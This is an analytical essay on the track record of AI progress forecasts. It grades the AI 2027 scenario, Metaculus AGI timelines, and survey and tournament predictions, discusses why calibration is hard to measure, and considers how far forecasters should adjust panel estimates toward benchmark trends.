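In 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. It gives dates but no probabilities, so nobody can test its calibration. However, one of its authors says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so people can check whether that median was too early.

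The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, 13 months of progress in the scenario would take 20 months. The errors varied across forecasts. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

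The result also depends on how the graders average their predictions. Averaging the categories gives 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which the authors consider less important than what the systems can do, so their preference for averaging categories is reasonable.

The estimate for coding time horizons is just as sensitive. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central version of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. One of the graders explains in a comment on Second Thoughts that the score for how much AI speeds up software research was low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. If the original estimate was too high, the score is a poor measure of the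 pace of change since then.

By August 2026, the project's estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses 75 percent as its central figure. The authors had also dropped old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, when SWE-bench Verified scores were far behind the forecast. The increase from 65 to 75 percent therefore doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up. The largest error was now in the prediction about public attention to AI, which had not increased at all in the survey the authors used, although they suspect the survey is a poor measure.

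Members of the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In November 2026, the project titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Redwood Research's posts show a similar reversal. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the chance of early automation, partly because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. In a 2026 post, Redwood Research reported that several new systems in a row had exceeded the author's expectations. A forecaster who had learned from 2025 to expect slower progress would have been wrong the following year.

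### When the date keeps moving

In the best-known moving forecast, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters predict when a single system will pass a set of specified tests. Between August 2025 and late July 2026, the community's median moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. This may look like forecasters correcting a prediction that was too optimistic.

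But a median should move later when an event doesn't happen. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25 percent chance of success by 9 January 2026, 50 percent by 19 April 2027 and 75 percent by 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the chance of success by late July 2026 was about 36 percent. Once that time had passed without success, 64 percent remained. Adding half of that to the first 36 percent gives 68 percent, so the new median should be the date by which the forecast originally gave a 68 percent chance, which is around the middle of 2029.

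The actual median in July 2026 was almost a year earlier than that. By this calculation, the forecasters had become more optimistic about the remaining time, even though their median date had moved later. How much more optimistic they became is uncertain, because the community's members changed over the year and the calculation uses only three points from their forecast.

The size of the shift also depends on the starting month. In February 2025, the Metaculus median was October 2027, and over the following year and a half or so it moved only ten months later. No system has yet met the conditions, so the shift shows how opinions changed but can't be used to judge whether any of the forecasts was right.

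### Do benchmarks run ahead of the real world?

One popular explanation of these errors is that AI systems do better on benchmarks than people expect but affect the world more slowly. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI is becoming impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful at the slower rate sceptics predict. The 2022 tournament and the expert panel fit the claim about benchmarks, and the forecasts about public concern fit the claim about slower effects.

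Revenue is the main problem for this explanation. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were unusually optimistic about AI, yet they expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the opposite of the usual account. SWE-bench Verified doesn't fit either, because survey respondents and AI 2027 both predicted faster progress on it than occurred.

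A better explanation, which Epoch AI also suggests, is that forecasters have less data on AI's wider effects and so make larger errors about them, in both directions. Revenue, public concern, company valuations and risk ratings have little in common except that they aren't benchmarks. A forecaster who adjusts all of these forecasts in the same direction assumes a connection that the record doesn't support.

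### Why the record can't show calibration

So few questions have resolved that most stated probabilities can be compared with only a handful of outcomes. If Metaculus's 64 yes-or-no questions were spread evenly over ten probability bins, each bin would have about six, and the observed frequency in the middle bins would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

The outcomes also share a cause. One advance in training can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use in the same year, and one slow year can make every optimistic forecast look wrong. If the outcomes of the 64 Metaculus questions had an average correlation of only 0.1, after allowing for the forecasts, they would provide about as much evidence as nine independent outcomes. We therefore need data from more years, rather than more questions about the same year, to learn whether forecasters have a lasting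 bias.

The tests keep changing. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, while the forecasts for that year were still open. Epoch AI also revised the final OSWorld score from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its review, which doubled the median forecast's error. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk ratings before the forecasting question about it could resolve. OpenAI also found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, so some of the shortfall there may be due to the benchmark, although Epoch AI doubted this in its review.

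People sometimes disagree about whether a milestone has happened. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes how the Institute's panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Institute reported that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. Dominus (2026) replies in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster on the leaderboard, human or machine, clearly beat the market prices that the benchmark gave them. Anyone testing calibration would need to settle that disagreement before counting the forecast.

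Selective reporting adds another bias. AI companies choose which benchmark scores to publish, and the final RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro because there were no results for two strong rivals. Well-known predictions are also a poor sample of what people believed, because people share and remember bold ones. *2025 in AI predictions* lists two that were wrong. One person gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI system would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and another offered to bet up to $100,000 on AGI.

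Publishing every prediction helps readers judge calibration, but only if the predictions have probabilities. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A full-hit rate of 48 percent would be excellent calibration for forecasts given a 50 percent chance and poor for forecasts given 80 percent. The report's forecasts had no stated probabilities, so readers can't tell how well calibrated they were.

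### How far to lean

A forecaster can still learn something about the direction of the error. Suppose she treats the four AI results from the 2022 tournament as one event, to which the superforecasters gave about 10 percent. If they underestimated AI progress so badly that the event was nearly certain, it was about 10 times as likely as they thought. That likelihood ratio raises a 20 percent prior that they were this far off to about 72 percent. The experts gave the event about 25 percent, so for them the ratio is 4 and the same prior rises to 50 percent.

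The panel's programming forecast supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because the problem set was small. So when a broad panel's benchmark forecast is below the trend, it is reasonable to adjust the panel's number upward. The record doesn't support adjusting upward from the trend, or from the forecasts of people who follow AI closely, whose median benchmark forecasts for 2025 were about right.

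The size of that lean should depend on how far the panel and the trend disagree, and if they agree, the forecaster has no reason to lean. If the panel puts the chance of reaching a benchmark threshold at 20 percent and the trend implies 50, she could go halfway and report 35. Halfway is a compromise, because there are too few results to calculate the best fraction.

For revenue, public opinion and other wider effects, a forecaster should keep the median her evidence supports and widen the range. A range from half to twice the median would have barely included actual revenue in 2025 but missed public concern, which was less than a third of the forecast.

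An adjustment based on past benchmark forecasts may not suit more distant questions. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 percent. Both groups underestimated progress on the benchmarks, which is some reason to suspect these numbers are also too low. But participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, so we can't tell from the results so far whose long-range forecasts to trust.
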